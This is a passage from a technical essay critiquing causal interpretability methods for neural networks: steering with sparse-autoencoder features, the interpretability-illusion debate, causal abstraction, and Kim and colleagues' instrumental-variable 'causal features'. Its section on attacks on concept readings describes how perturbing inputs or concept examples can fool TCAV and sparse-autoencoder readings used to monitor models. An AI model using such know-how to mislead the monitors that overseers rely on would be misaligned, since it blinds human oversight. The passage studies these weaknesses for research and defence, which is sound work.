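
where $f$ lists the values of the new features and $\hat h$ is the reconstructed pattern. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second penalizes the use of many features at once, so most of them are zero for any patch. Here $h$ had 768 numbers and $f$ had 24,576, and the autoencoder learned from 100 million activity patterns.

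To test what a feature does, Stevens and colleagues encode a pattern, change one feature from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, decode the result, and add back the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$. The error then cancels, and what remains is

$$h' = h + (f_i' - f_i)\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the dictionary direction for feature $i$. The procedure is therefore steering along a direction that the autoencoder has chosen.

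One bird classifier distinguishes 200 species with 79.9% accuracy, using features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. Suppressing a feature that seemed to respond to blue feathers changed the label on a photograph of a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed a tropical kingbird to a grey kingbird, and suppressing a feature for dark necklace markings changed a Canada warbler to a Wilson's warbler. In a second network, which labels every region of a picture, suppressing "sand" changed the sandy regions to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest almost unchanged. Suppressing "car" removed the labels from the cars, but also from a van.

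These results are more informative than a change to just any label, because the new label is the one we would expect if the feature had the proposed meaning. But they are selected examples, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such edits work. Clark's nutcracker might also have been the second-highest-scoring label for this photograph before the edit, in which case many other changes could have produced the same label.

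Suppressing a randomly chosen feature would be a useful comparison. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes this control in its design, along with a second in which the activity passes through the autoencoder with no feature changed. The second control is necessary because the experiment replaces the original activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and reconstruction errors alone could change the label.

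The names of the features need checking too. Stevens and colleagues looked in DINOv2, a network trained without text, for a counterpart to a CLIP feature that responds to Brazilian landmarks and the Brazilian flag. The closest feature responded to their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests names by matching features to concepts that people have annotated. It then edits one attribute of a picture and measures whether the matched feature alone responds, and in the right direction. The paper reports that larger dictionaries can do worse on this test, so having more features doesn't guarantee clearer ones.

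### A swap that opens a new pathway

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit $a$ is +1 on pictures with a bird and −1 on pictures without one, but later layers ignore it. Unit $b$ is 0 on every picture, though later layers would respond strongly if it ever changed. The information that the network really uses bypasses this layer, as it can in many modern networks, which add a layer's input to its output. Call the bypassing value $r$, which is also +1 with a bird and −1 without. The network answers "bird" if

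$$s = r + 2b$$

is positive.

A researcher now tests the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. A bird picture has the pattern $(a, b) = (1, 0)$, whose value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$. A bus picture has $(-1, 0)$, with a value of $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference is $\sqrt{2}$, so swapping the bird's value into the run on the bus gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

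The score rises from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, and the network classifies the bus as a bird. The network doesn't use the diagonal to recognize birds in ordinary pictures, even though the diagonal correlates perfectly with birds and swapping it flips the decision. The swap moved information from $a$, which has no effect on the score, into $b$, which can change the score but plays no part in ordinary decisions. It also produced values that don't occur in ordinary pictures, where $a$ is never 0 and $b$ is never 1.

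Only the partial swap flips the label. A swap along $a$ alone would not flip it, because later layers ignore $a$, and neither would a swap along $b$ alone, because $b$ is 0 on both pictures. Swapping both units completely turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, which changes only $a$, so the label stays the same.

The diagonal is causal in the network by Woodward's definition, since intervening on it changes the output. But the swap doesn't establish that the diagonal takes part in the network's decisions about ordinary pictures, which researchers usually also mean when they call a feature causal.

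The example simplifies one from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They also found the effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. In the task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". To do this, GPT-2 keeps track of which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find a direction where swapping the values between sentences with the names in opposite order would make the model prefer "John".

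They applied it to the hidden units of one layer, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, and to the residual stream, the main pathway that all layers read from and add to. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Hidden units of the layer | Residual stream |
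|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activity pattern | −8% | 123.6% |

The "ignored part" lies in directions that don't affect later computation. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so the experiment there used directions that don't affect three components known to read the name's position. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. In the hidden units, as in the two-unit example, swapping one direction has a large effect, while swapping the whole pattern has almost none.

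Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions are probably common, because the layer has 3,072 hidden units but passes on only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 independent directions therefore have no effect, and some of them probably correlate with whatever the researcher is looking for. The late layer of the image classifier VGG-16 described earlier has even more directions with no effect (20,992), but this alone doesn't show that it also has the dormant directions.

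### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues criticised. They accept that the phenomenon is probably common but see it as a fact about how networks spread information over many units. Activity patterns vary with the input, and there is no reason to expect this variation to avoid directions that later layers ignore.

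Their main objection is to the test in the second row of the table, which removes the ignored part of a direction and checks whether the effect shrinks. They apply it to Makelov and colleagues' toy network, with the value $r$ placed inside the layer as a third unit, $c$, instead of bypassing it. For an input $x$, the pattern is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2b + c = x$. Everyone agrees that $c$ carries the information here. Replacing $c$ in a run on input 1 with its value from a run on input 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But the direction of $c$, $(0, 0, 1)$, has an ignored part of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

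This result depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. They say that rescaling it to length 1 would make the apparent illusion larger, but putting the rescaled direction into the swapping formula gives an output of 5, the full effect. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because the misleading diagonal then gives 5 too. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6 and does better than the correct direction. In this toy network, neither version of the test shows which direction is correct.

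The test works in the two-unit example because the real information bypasses the layer. Removing the ignored part of the diagonal leaves only $b$, and swapping $b$ has no effect. GPT-2's hidden layer is more like this example. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between real and misleading directions is artificial in their toy network, because rotating the axes exchanges their roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the layer's units with activity that bypasses them.

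Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because the direction in the hidden units changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and a large percentage change in preference can be trivial. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference disappears, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, and that three components with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues made a larger GPT-2 model give the wrong city for a landmark, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for anything else.

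The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what a swap is supposed to explain. The diagonal is a discovery about what a network can be made to do, but it doesn't explain how the network classified a particular photograph, because it had no part in that decision. Comparing a partial swap with a swap of the whole pattern would expose the problem in the two-unit example and did so in GPT-2.

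### Patterns that never occur naturally

The pattern $(0, 1)$ is off-distribution, meaning that ordinary data do not produce patterns like it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) found that a variety of common interventions produce off-distribution patterns, and they distinguish harmless cases from pernicious ones. In the two-unit example, raising $a$ to 7 would be harmless because later layers ignore $a$. Raising $b$ to 1 is pernicious if we want to know how the network normally decides, because it activates a hidden pathway.

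An intervention can produce an unnatural combination of values even if each value is ordinary. Suppose a beak feature and a feather feature are always both 0 or both 1. Swapping only the beak feature from a bird into a bus gives (1, 0), which never occurs normally. Setting 20 units to zero while the network processes a picture of a ski resort could have a similar effect, even though zero is a normal value for each unit. In Bau and colleagues' experiment, the network still recognised other scenes after the units were removed, so it didn't fail generally, but it may still have responded unusually to ski resorts.

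How far a pattern is from natural ones doesn't show whether the departure matters. In the two-unit example, $a = 7$ is much further from anything natural than $b = 1$, yet only $b = 1$ changes the answer. A changed answer isn't enough evidence either, because intervening on a feature that the network does use should also change the answer. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), part of the difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

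Grant and colleagues partly address this problem with a penalty that keeps the altered activity close to natural activity along the dimensions that matter causally. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures from natural activity, and they tested it only in a few simple settings. They have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful to a given claim. In their view, any departure could be harmful unless it lies entirely in directions that later layers ignore.

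### From single features to whole algorithms

Besides testing single features, researchers can use interventions to test a whole hypothesis about how a network reaches its answer. According to the theory of causal abstraction, a simple algorithm describes a network correctly if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Suppose a classifier seems to compute "bird if there is a beak and there are feathers". This algorithm has two variables, $B$ for the beak and $F$ for the feathers, and we assign each one a direction in feature space. We then run the network on a picture with a beak but no feathers, and replace the value along $F$'s direction with the value from a picture with feathers but no beak. Neither picture contains a bird, but the algorithm now has $B = 1$ and $F = 1$, so it outputs "bird". If the network outputs "bird"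 too, the swap counts as a success. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps that succeed over many pairs of pictures.

This test is demanding because the algorithm has to predict answers that the network doesn't give for either original picture. Wu and colleagues consider an algorithm with 100% accuracy a faithful explanation for the set of interventions tested, and the higher an algorithm's accuracy, the more confidence they have in it. But they warn that a high score can be uninteresting, because an "algorithm" that merely returns the answer is an abstraction of any network that returns the same answer.

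Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that without further restrictions, causal abstraction is trivial. We can reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. An algorithm describes a network if some map between activity patterns and the algorithm's variables makes the swaps come out as the algorithm predicts.
2. The map may be any function, however complicated.
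3. Different inputs produce different activity patterns, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover from a pattern whatever the algorithm needs to know about the input.
4. For each answer the algorithm can give, some activity pattern makes the later layers give that answer.
5. Therefore, we can map the network onto almost any algorithm, and the existence of such a map says little about how the network works.

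A network with a single hidden number $h$ that answers "bird" if $h > 0.5$ illustrates this. Suppose it receives four kinds of picture:

| Picture | $h$ | Answer | First map: beak, feathers | Second map: beak, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak and feathers | 0.9 | "bird" | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Beak only | 0.1 | "no bird" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Feathers only | 0.2 | "no bird" | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Neither | 0.3 | "no bird" | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

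With the first map, the network seems to check for a beak and for feathers. To set "feathers" to 1 in a picture with only a beak, we look up (1, 1) in the table and replace 0.1 with 0.9. The network then outputs "bird", as predicted. With the second map, the network seems to check for a beak and for "agreement", which is 1 when the beak and feathers are both present or both absent. Setting "agreement" to 1 in the same picture also replaces 0.1 with 0.9. Every swap gives the predicted output under both maps, so both algorithms score 100%. But this part of the network only compares one number with 0.5, and the features "feathers" and "agreement" come from the lookup table.

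Sutter and colleagues also tried flexible maps on networks with random weights, which have learned no algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy still exceeded 80%.

The most obvious reply is to reject the second premise. Most research on causal abstraction assumes that networks encode information linearly, so that each variable corresponds to a direction or a set of directions. This assumption would exclude both maps in the example, because a single number can't provide separate directions for two variables. However, some features may not be encoded linearly. Researchers would miss these if they used only linear maps, but with unrestricted maps they can find features that aren't there.

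Another reply is to fit the map on many pictures and test it on new ones, as Wu and colleagues insist researchers should. A lookup table would fail this test because it has no entry for a new picture. But a flexible map could pass by learning to recognise beaks from the activity pattern, even if the network had never learned to recognise them. Researchers therefore need to know how much of a good score could come from the map alone, which is one reason to compare trained networks with random ones.

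One could also accept that several algorithms can describe the same network. Wu and colleagues point out that $x - x + x$ copies its input in two different ways, so a network that computes it has no single correct description. This is a good answer when there are a few related descriptions, but a much less satisfying one if almost every algorithm qualifies, because "the network uses a beak feature" would then rule out almost nothing.

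### Attacks on the concept readings

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools translate activity patterns into concepts that people understand. An attacker can target this translation without changing the network's classifications.

A widely used tool called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, works as follows. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher collects pictures of stripes and unrelated pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activity patterns. The direction $v$ perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector for stripes. If $s(h)$ is the network's zebra score, then

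$$S = \langle \nabla_h s(h),\, v\rangle$$

is the rate at which the score rises when we take a tiny step along $v$. TCAV reports the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. Stevens and colleagues describe the method as one that can only reveal correlations. This is a little harsh, since $S$ measures the effect of a very small steering intervention, though the claim that $v$ stands for stripes does rest on correlation.

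*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) shows that perturbing the pictures that define a concept can make polka dots seem important for recognising zebras, or stripes seem unimportant. The same kind of attack worked against faceted feature visualisation, which uses example pictures to steer a computed image towards one aspect of what a unit responds to.

A simple example shows how a small change could have such a large effect on TCAV. Suppose the gradient of the zebra score is (0, 1) for every zebra photograph, and pictures with polka dots differ from other pictures by (1, −0.1) on average. If we use this difference as the concept vector, $S = -0.1$ for every photograph, and the TCAV score is 0%. If perturbing the polka-dot pictures shifts their average by 0.2 along the second axis, the vector becomes (1, 0.1) and the TCAV score rises to 100%, even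 though the network and the zebra photographs haven't changed.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, at least in language models. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes to the input could alter the autoencoders' concept readings in most of the scenarios tested, without noticeably affecting the model's own activations. The paper concludes that these readings may be unsuitable for monitoring a model unless researchers can make them more stable.

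The autoencoder's threshold is one possible cause of this. Suppose a feature has the value $\max(0, \langle h, w\rangle - 0.5)$, where $h$ and $w$ both have length 1. If $\langle h, w\rangle = 0.48$, the feature is off. Moving the activity pattern $h$ by 0.05 along $w$ raises the inner product to 0.53, so the feature switches on and would now appear in a list of active concepts. But $h$ has moved by only 5% of its length, and the output of the later layers may barely change.

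When an adversarial picture activates a "bird" feature in an autoencoder, the error may lie only in the autoencoder, so the activation doesn't show that the classifier has mistaken anything for a bird. This doesn't apply to neuron 147, which is one of the classifier's own units. To test an autoencoder feature, a researcher could undo the change along its direction while the classifier processes the noisy picture. If this corrects a wrong label, the change contributed to the mistake. If the label was correct all along, the only error was in reading the feature as "bird".

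## The claim that causal features survive worst-case counterfactuals

Kim and colleagues also change activity inside a network, but they replace a layer's whole activity pattern instead of one feature. They train a small network, $h$, to turn the disturbance an attack causes in this layer into "causal features" that lead to the right label. They train a second small network, $g$, to make the disturbance as harmful as possible. Because $h$ succeeds, and pictures computed from its output show the right object, they conclude that causal features keep their meaning despite worst-case counterfactuals.

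Their method adapts instrumental variables, a technique that economists use when they can't run an experiment.

### How instrumental variables work

In the earlier schooling example, ability and family background distort estimates of how schooling affects earnings. The economist David Card addressed this problem by using how close people lived to a college. Living near one makes longer schooling more likely, but presumably doesn't affect wages in any other way. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

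Suppose people near a college average 13.5 years of schooling and earn 15.50 dollars an hour, while everyone else averages 13 years and earns 15 dollars. If the two groups are equally able on average, the extra half year of schooling explains the extra 50 cents, so a full year is worth 1 dollar an hour. Comparing people directly by their schooling might suggest 2 dollars, because those who stay in school longer also tend to be more able. For an instrument $Z$, a treatment $T$ and an outcome $Y$ with a linear relationship, the estimate is

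$$\text{effect of } T \text{ on } Y = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,T)}.$$

A valid instrument has to meet three conditions:

- **Relevance.** It is related to the treatment.
- **Exclusion restriction.** It affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- **Unconfoundedness.** It is unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome.

If ambitious families move to college towns, for instance, their children may earn more for other reasons, and the estimate will be too high. A re-analysis of Card's data with the software package ivmodels therefore also accounts for region and family background, among other things.

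When the relationship may not be linear, we look for a function $h$ whose errors average zero at every value of the instrument:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y - h(T)\mid Z\,] = 0$$

Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models*, turn this into a game against an opponent $g$ that looks for values of $Z$ where the errors don't cancel:

$$\min_h \max_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-h(T))\cdot g(Z)\big]$$

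Suppose $h$ adds 2 dollars for each year of schooling instead of 1. Its predictions are then 25 cents too high on average for people near a college and 25 cents too low for the rest. The opponent can expose this by choosing $g = -1$ for people near a college and $g = +1$ for the rest, which makes the average product 0.25. If $h$ adds 1 dollar for each year, both average errors are zero, and the average product is zero for every choice of $g$.

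The opponent must be able to replace $g$ with $-g$ so that it can expose errors in either direction. Dikkala and colleagues also penalise large values of $g$, since otherwise the opponent could multiply a tiny error by a million.

### From schooling to feature space

Kim and colleagues attack each picture given to an adversarially trained network. They then compare the activity in the last convolutional layer for the original picture, $F_{natural}$, with the activity for the attacked one, $F_{adv}$.

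| | Schooling | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument $Z$ | living near a college | $F_{adv} - F_{natural}$ |
| Treatment $T$ | years of schooling | $F_{adv}$ |
| Outcome $Y$ | earnings | causal features |
| Confounders | ability, family background | candidates include excessive linearity, statistical fluctuations and non-robust features |
| Estimator $h$ | predicts earnings from schooling | turns a change in the features into another change |
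| Opponent $g$ | looks for groups where the errors don't cancel | turns the attack's change into a more harmful one |

None of the objections below comes from a published critique. They follow from the formulas and numbers in the paper.

A network's linearity is an odd choice of confounder because it doesn't vary from picture to picture, so it can't create a correlation across pictures. Ability can distort the schooling estimate because it varies from person to person. Linearity is a proposed explanation of why the attacks work, not a variable that influences both $T$ and $Y$. Non-robust features are a better candidate because they do vary between pictures.

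It also isn't clear what the instrument adds, because a researcher who studies a network can run the experiment that an economist can't.

The outcome is a bigger problem because nobody has a list of correct causal features, whereas an economist can look up people's earnings. Kim and colleagues therefore judge $h$ by adding its output to the natural features, running the remaining layers and checking the probability of the true label. Under this test, the "causal features" are whatever $h$ has to add for the network to answer correctly.

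### The game and a wrong sign

Let $p_g$ be the probability of the true label when the remaining layers receive $F_{natural} + g(Z)$, and $p_h$ the probability when they receive $F_{natural} + h(g(Z))$. In one example from the paper's slides, the true label is "frog", $g$ pushes the features towards "car", and $h$ has to push them back towards "frog".

Kim and colleagues use only the entry for the true label, whose target is $\log 1 = 0$. The game they print then reduces to

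$$\min_h \max_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[(0-\log p_h)\cdot \log p_g\big].$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the first factor is at least zero, the second is at most zero, and the product is at most zero. Suppose $p_g = 0.1$. The product is 0.105 × (−2.303) = −0.24 if $h$ raises the probability of the true label to 0.9, and −5.30 if $h$ leaves it at 0.1. Since $h$ is supposed to minimise this value, the formula as printed pushes $h$ towards the wrong answer and $g$ towards the right one, which reverses their intended roles.

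The slides by Kim and colleagues mention the assumption that the moment, the quantity the two networks play for, is "semi-positive". This would be true if the second factor were $-\log p_g$:

$$\min_h \max_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[(-\log p_h)\cdot(-\log p_g)\big]$$

The two values above are then 0.24 and 5.30, so $h$ favors the right answer, as intended. The reported accuracies also fit this version, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the experiments.

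Both factors are now ordinary classification losses. The estimator $h$ learns to make the network answer correctly, and the pictures that $g$ damages most get the most weight. This is a sensible training objective, but it no longer serves the purpose of an instrumental variable. In Card's study, the effects of ability cancel because each group contains many people of above-average and below-average ability. Here, the errors all have the same sign, so they can't cancel. The paper also notes that each $Z$ goes with only one treatment, $g(Z)$, so the average error given $Z$ is a single error. The guarantees that Dikkala and colleagues prove for their game don't carry over either, because they require an opponent that can reverse its sign, which a log-probability cannot do.

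Kim and colleagues add a penalty to stop $g$ from producing activity that the network could never have. The opponent then maximises the original expression minus

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Z[\,Z-g(Z)\,]\big|^2.$$

The penalty is derived from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random noise. As printed, the penalty only keeps the average of $g(Z)$ close to the average of $Z$. If $g$ pushed half the pictures far in one direction and the other half equally far in the opposite direction, the penalty would not change.

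The penalty still seems to help in practice. To check for lopsided predictions, Kim and colleagues counted how often $h$ led to each predicted class, then divided the smallest count by the largest. This ratio was much higher with the penalty on both datasets they tested, so the predictions were more evenly spread over the classes.

### An estimator that does nothing

Kim and colleagues then ran four combinations of features through the remaining layers and measured accuracy:

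| Combination | What the remaining layers receive | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial causal (AC) | $F_{natural} + h(Z)$ | highest |
| Counterfactual causal (CC) | $F_{natural} + h(g(Z))$ | second |
| Adversarial (Adv) | $F_{natural} + Z$ | third |
| Counterfactual (CF) | $F_{natural} + g(Z)$ | lowest |

They did this for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with three attacks. Both combinations that use $h$ did much better than the attacked features. Accuracy also stayed high under a strong attack with a type of perturbation they describe as unseen. They take this as evidence that the causal features can withstand many kinds of perturbation.

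However, every combination includes the natural features. If $h$ always returned zero, the remaining layers would receive $F_{natural}$ and classify the picture as if nobody had attacked it. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy would be 78.5%, which is 33.7 percentage points above the 44.8% under a standard multi-step attack, even though the estimator contributed nothing.

An $h$ that ignores its input would also have the same accuracy against the worst possible counterfactual as against none, because $g$ can affect $h$'s result only through that input. The relevant comparison is between AC and the clean picture, rather than AC and Adv.

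Kim and colleagues say they added the natural features back because the estimated features could otherwise be "imaginary", meaning that the network could never produce them. This is a legitimate concern, since off-distribution activity can be misleading. But adding the natural features back gives $h$ a nearly complete answer to the problem it is supposed to solve.

In their defence, they trained $h$ rather than setting it to zero, so it may have learned something more interesting. If AC were more accurate than the clean picture, $h$ would have to be adding something, but it could get what it adds from the label.

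### What the instrument reveals about the label

An attack that lowers the probability of the true label has to use that label, so $Z$ can contain information about it. This is as if an economist had looked up everyone's earnings before deciding who should live near a college.

A simple case shows how $h$ could use this. Suppose the remaining layers are linear, and let the margin be the score for "bird" minus the highest score for any other class. For one bird picture, the margin is −0.5, so the network gets it wrong even without an attack. The attack lowers the margin by 1, to −1.5. If $h(Z) = -Z$, the margin instead rises by 1, to 0.5, and the network answers "bird". This $h$ encodes nothing about birds, but it improves on the clean result by reversing an attack that was computed using the correct label.

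So if AC is no more accurate than the clean picture, $h$ may only have removed the attack, and if AC is more accurate, $h$ may have read the label from $Z$. Neither result would show that $h$ found a feature of the object.

Kim and colleagues' checks on their instrument support this suspicion. The table gives the ranges across VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

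| Dataset | Accuracy from random guessing | Accuracy with $T$ | Accuracy with $Z$ alone | Correlation of $Z$ and $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 44.8–48.7% | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| SVHN | 10% | 52.1–56.7% | 0.0% | 0.8–0.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | 21.5–25.5% | 0.0% | 0.7–0.8 |

They take the 0.0% as evidence for the exclusion restriction, which says that $Z$ can't help with the prediction unless it comes with natural features. But if $Z$ carried no information about the label, accuracy would be about 10%. CIFAR-10's ten classes are the same size, so a network that guessed at random or always gave the same answer would get about 1,000 of the 10,000 test pictures right. To get practically all of them wrong, the network has to avoid the true label, which it can only do if $Z$ varies with that label. Unless something went wrong in the measurement, we could use the network's answer to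 $Z$ to rule out one of the ten classes practically every time.

We would expect this from an attack that pushes the features away from the true label. It also explains why the opposite direction is so useful to $h$.

Kim and colleagues support unconfoundedness with the accuracy with $T$. They argue that adversarial training can be seen as an attempt to make the network's errors independent of $Z$, and that the remaining accuracy shows it worked. But at 44.8% accuracy, the network still misclassifies more than half of the attacked pictures, and accuracy doesn't measure whether the errors are independent of $Z$. They probably aren't, since the attack computes $Z$ from the picture, the label and the network, which also determine the errors.

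The instrument clearly meets the relevance condition. By definition, $T = F_{natural} + Z$, so $Z$ is part of the treatment.

Kim and colleagues also assume homogeneity, by which they mean that robustness stays high for all pictures, however much their natural features differ. *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2023), a follow-up by the same three researchers, casts doubt on this. They found that the robustness of adversarially trained networks differed greatly between classes, with a similar pattern across several network designs and defences. However, they tested ordinary attacked pictures, not the output of $h$.

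### The pictures

To find out whether causal features have meaning for people, Kim and colleagues used feature visualisation to turn activity patterns back into images. The images for natural features show the original object, while those for adversarial features shift towards the attack's label. The most striking images come from the opponent's features. In one ImageNet example, a fence with red flowers turns into something like a hen, with the flowers becoming a red comb and patterned feathers. In another, the people in a photograph labelled "croquet ball" come to resemble a langur, a kind of monkey. The images for AC show the original object clearly.

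We can reconstruct the argument for meaning like this:

1. The output of $h$ leads the network to the right label, even though $h$ trained against an opponent that tried to prevent this.
2. Pictures of this output show the right object.
3. If features lead to a label and pictures of them show the matching object, they have semantic meaning.
4. Therefore, the causal features have semantic meaning.

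The natural features are enough to make the first two premises true. If $h$ returned zero, the picture for AC would be the same as the picture for natural features, which also shows the right object. To learn what $h$ contributes, we would have to compare the two pictures and look for something that appears only with $h$.

By the third premise, the opponent's features also have meaning, because they lead to the label "hen" and their picture shows a hen. Kim and colleagues accept this and write that features from both networks "have causally semantic information". But then a recognisable picture can't distinguish a causal feature from a worst-case counterfactual. They differ in that the causal feature leads to the right label and the counterfactual to a wrong one, which we already knew from the accuracies.

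The networks were also adversarially trained, and such networks tend to produce recognisable pictures in any case.

The published pictures also don't support the words "despite the counterfactuals", because they show natural features, Adv, AC and CF, but not CC, the combination in which $h$ processes the opponent's changes. The AC pictures show that the object remains recognisable after $h$ has processed an ordinary attack, but they don't show what happens when $h$ processes a worst-case counterfactual.

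At least in the published examples, the opponent lowers the probability of "worm fence" by producing activity that looks like one particular other thing, although it could have used activity that looks like nothing. The hen pattern seems to be a good candidate for misrepresentation because the later layers treat it as a hen when there is no hen. However, this would be a finding about whole activity patterns in robust networks, not about a special class of causal features.

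Kim and colleagues intervene by replacing the activity in a layer, and the label changes. But if the later layers receive nothing else, as in VGG-16, replacing the whole pattern is bound to affect the output, and the change doesn't show which features in the pattern are responsible. The experiments also don't test whether anything that $h$ adds is causal in the world.

### Training networks on causal features

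The best evidence that $h$ learns something useful comes from training. Kim and colleagues can't use $h$ directly as a defence, because it needs both the original picture and the attacked one, and in practice nobody has the original. They use it to train a better network instead, with a method called CAFE:

1. They compute the causal features $F_{AC} = F_{natural} + h(Z)$ for a training picture $X$.
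2. They look for a small change to the picture that makes the network give nearly the same class probabilities as those features:

$$\delta_{causal} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\gamma} D_{KL}\big(f_{l+}(F_{AC})\,\|\,f(X+\delta)\big)$$

3. They run the changed picture through the network to get features $\hat F_{AC}$ that a real input can produce.
4. They train the network with an existing defence, but add a penalty to its loss:

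$$D_{KL}\big(f_{l+}(\hat F_{AC})\,\|\,f_{l+}(F_{adv})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the whole network, $f_{l+}$ is the part after the chosen layer, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty trains the network to respond to the attacked picture as it does to the helpfully altered one. The second step is an adversarial attack in reverse, a search for a barely visible change that makes the picture easier to classify correctly.

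Kim and colleagues added CAFE to five defences and tested them on three networks and three datasets. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under attacks that change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps.

| Defence | Clean pictures | With CAFE | Under AutoAttack | With CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.0% | 82.6% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| TRADES | 83.0% | 80.7% | 46.1% | 46.7% |
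| MART | 83.5% | 82.1% | 45.5% | 46.2% |
| AWP | 81.2% | 81.5% | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| HELP | 80.5% | 80.6% | 47.4% | 48.5% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 45 combinations of defence, network and dataset, by between 0.6 and 3.9 percentage points. The figures have no margins of error and some of the gains are small, but chance is very unlikely to have produced 45 improvements out of 45. Accuracy on clean pictures fell in 32 of the 45 cases, so part of the benefit may come from trading ordinary accuracy for robustness. This can't explain all the gains, because standard adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 improved both kinds of accuracy.

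I think the most persuasive argument for the study is that if the output of $h$ were meaningless, it would be a surprisingly good teacher. This is evidence that $h$ produces useful training targets, but targets can be useful without having the meaning that Kim and colleagues claim for them.

Suppose again that $h$ returns zero. The second step then doesn't need to change the picture, and the penalty compares the network's answers for the clean and attacked pictures. TRADES already penalises this difference, so if CAFE worked mainly in this way, it should add less to TRADES than to standard adversarial training. It does on CIFAR-10, where it adds 0.6 points to TRADES and 3.2 to standard adversarial training for ResNet-18. But on SVHN, the gains are 2.4 and 2.3 points, so CAFE probably does something more.

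The extra benefit might come from the label information in $Z$. If $h$ moves the features closer to the right answer than those of the clean picture, the network learns from an easier version of each picture. This could make training more effective even if $h$ contains no information about what birds or frogs look like. Training with $h$ fixed at zero would show how much $h$ contributes, and training with $h(Z) = -Z$ would show whether simply reversing the attack works equally well.

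### Measuring the effect of the perturbation itself

In their follow-up, Lee and colleagues use causal language more modestly. They treat the perturbation as the treatment and the network's prediction as the outcome, and ask how strongly one affects the other. They borrow double machine learning, a method that economists use to estimate the effect of, say, a drug dose on blood pressure when patients' characteristics influence both. In its simplest form, it assumes

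$$y = f(x) + \theta t + u, \qquad t = g(x) + v,$$

where $x$ stands for the characteristics, $t$ for the dose, $\theta$ for its effect, and $u$ and $v$ for errors. (These $f$ and $g$ are different functions from the ones above.) One model predicts the outcome from $x$, another predicts the dose, and the method estimates $\theta$ from what remains. Fitting the models on one half of the data and estimating $\theta$ on the other reduces bias from overfitting.

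For a network, $x$ is the picture and $t$ is a perturbation that succeeds in changing the label. Lee and colleagues derive the estimate

$$\hat\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[-\left(\frac{1}{p(t\mid x)}-1\right)\frac{\partial}{\partial t}f(x+t)\right].$$

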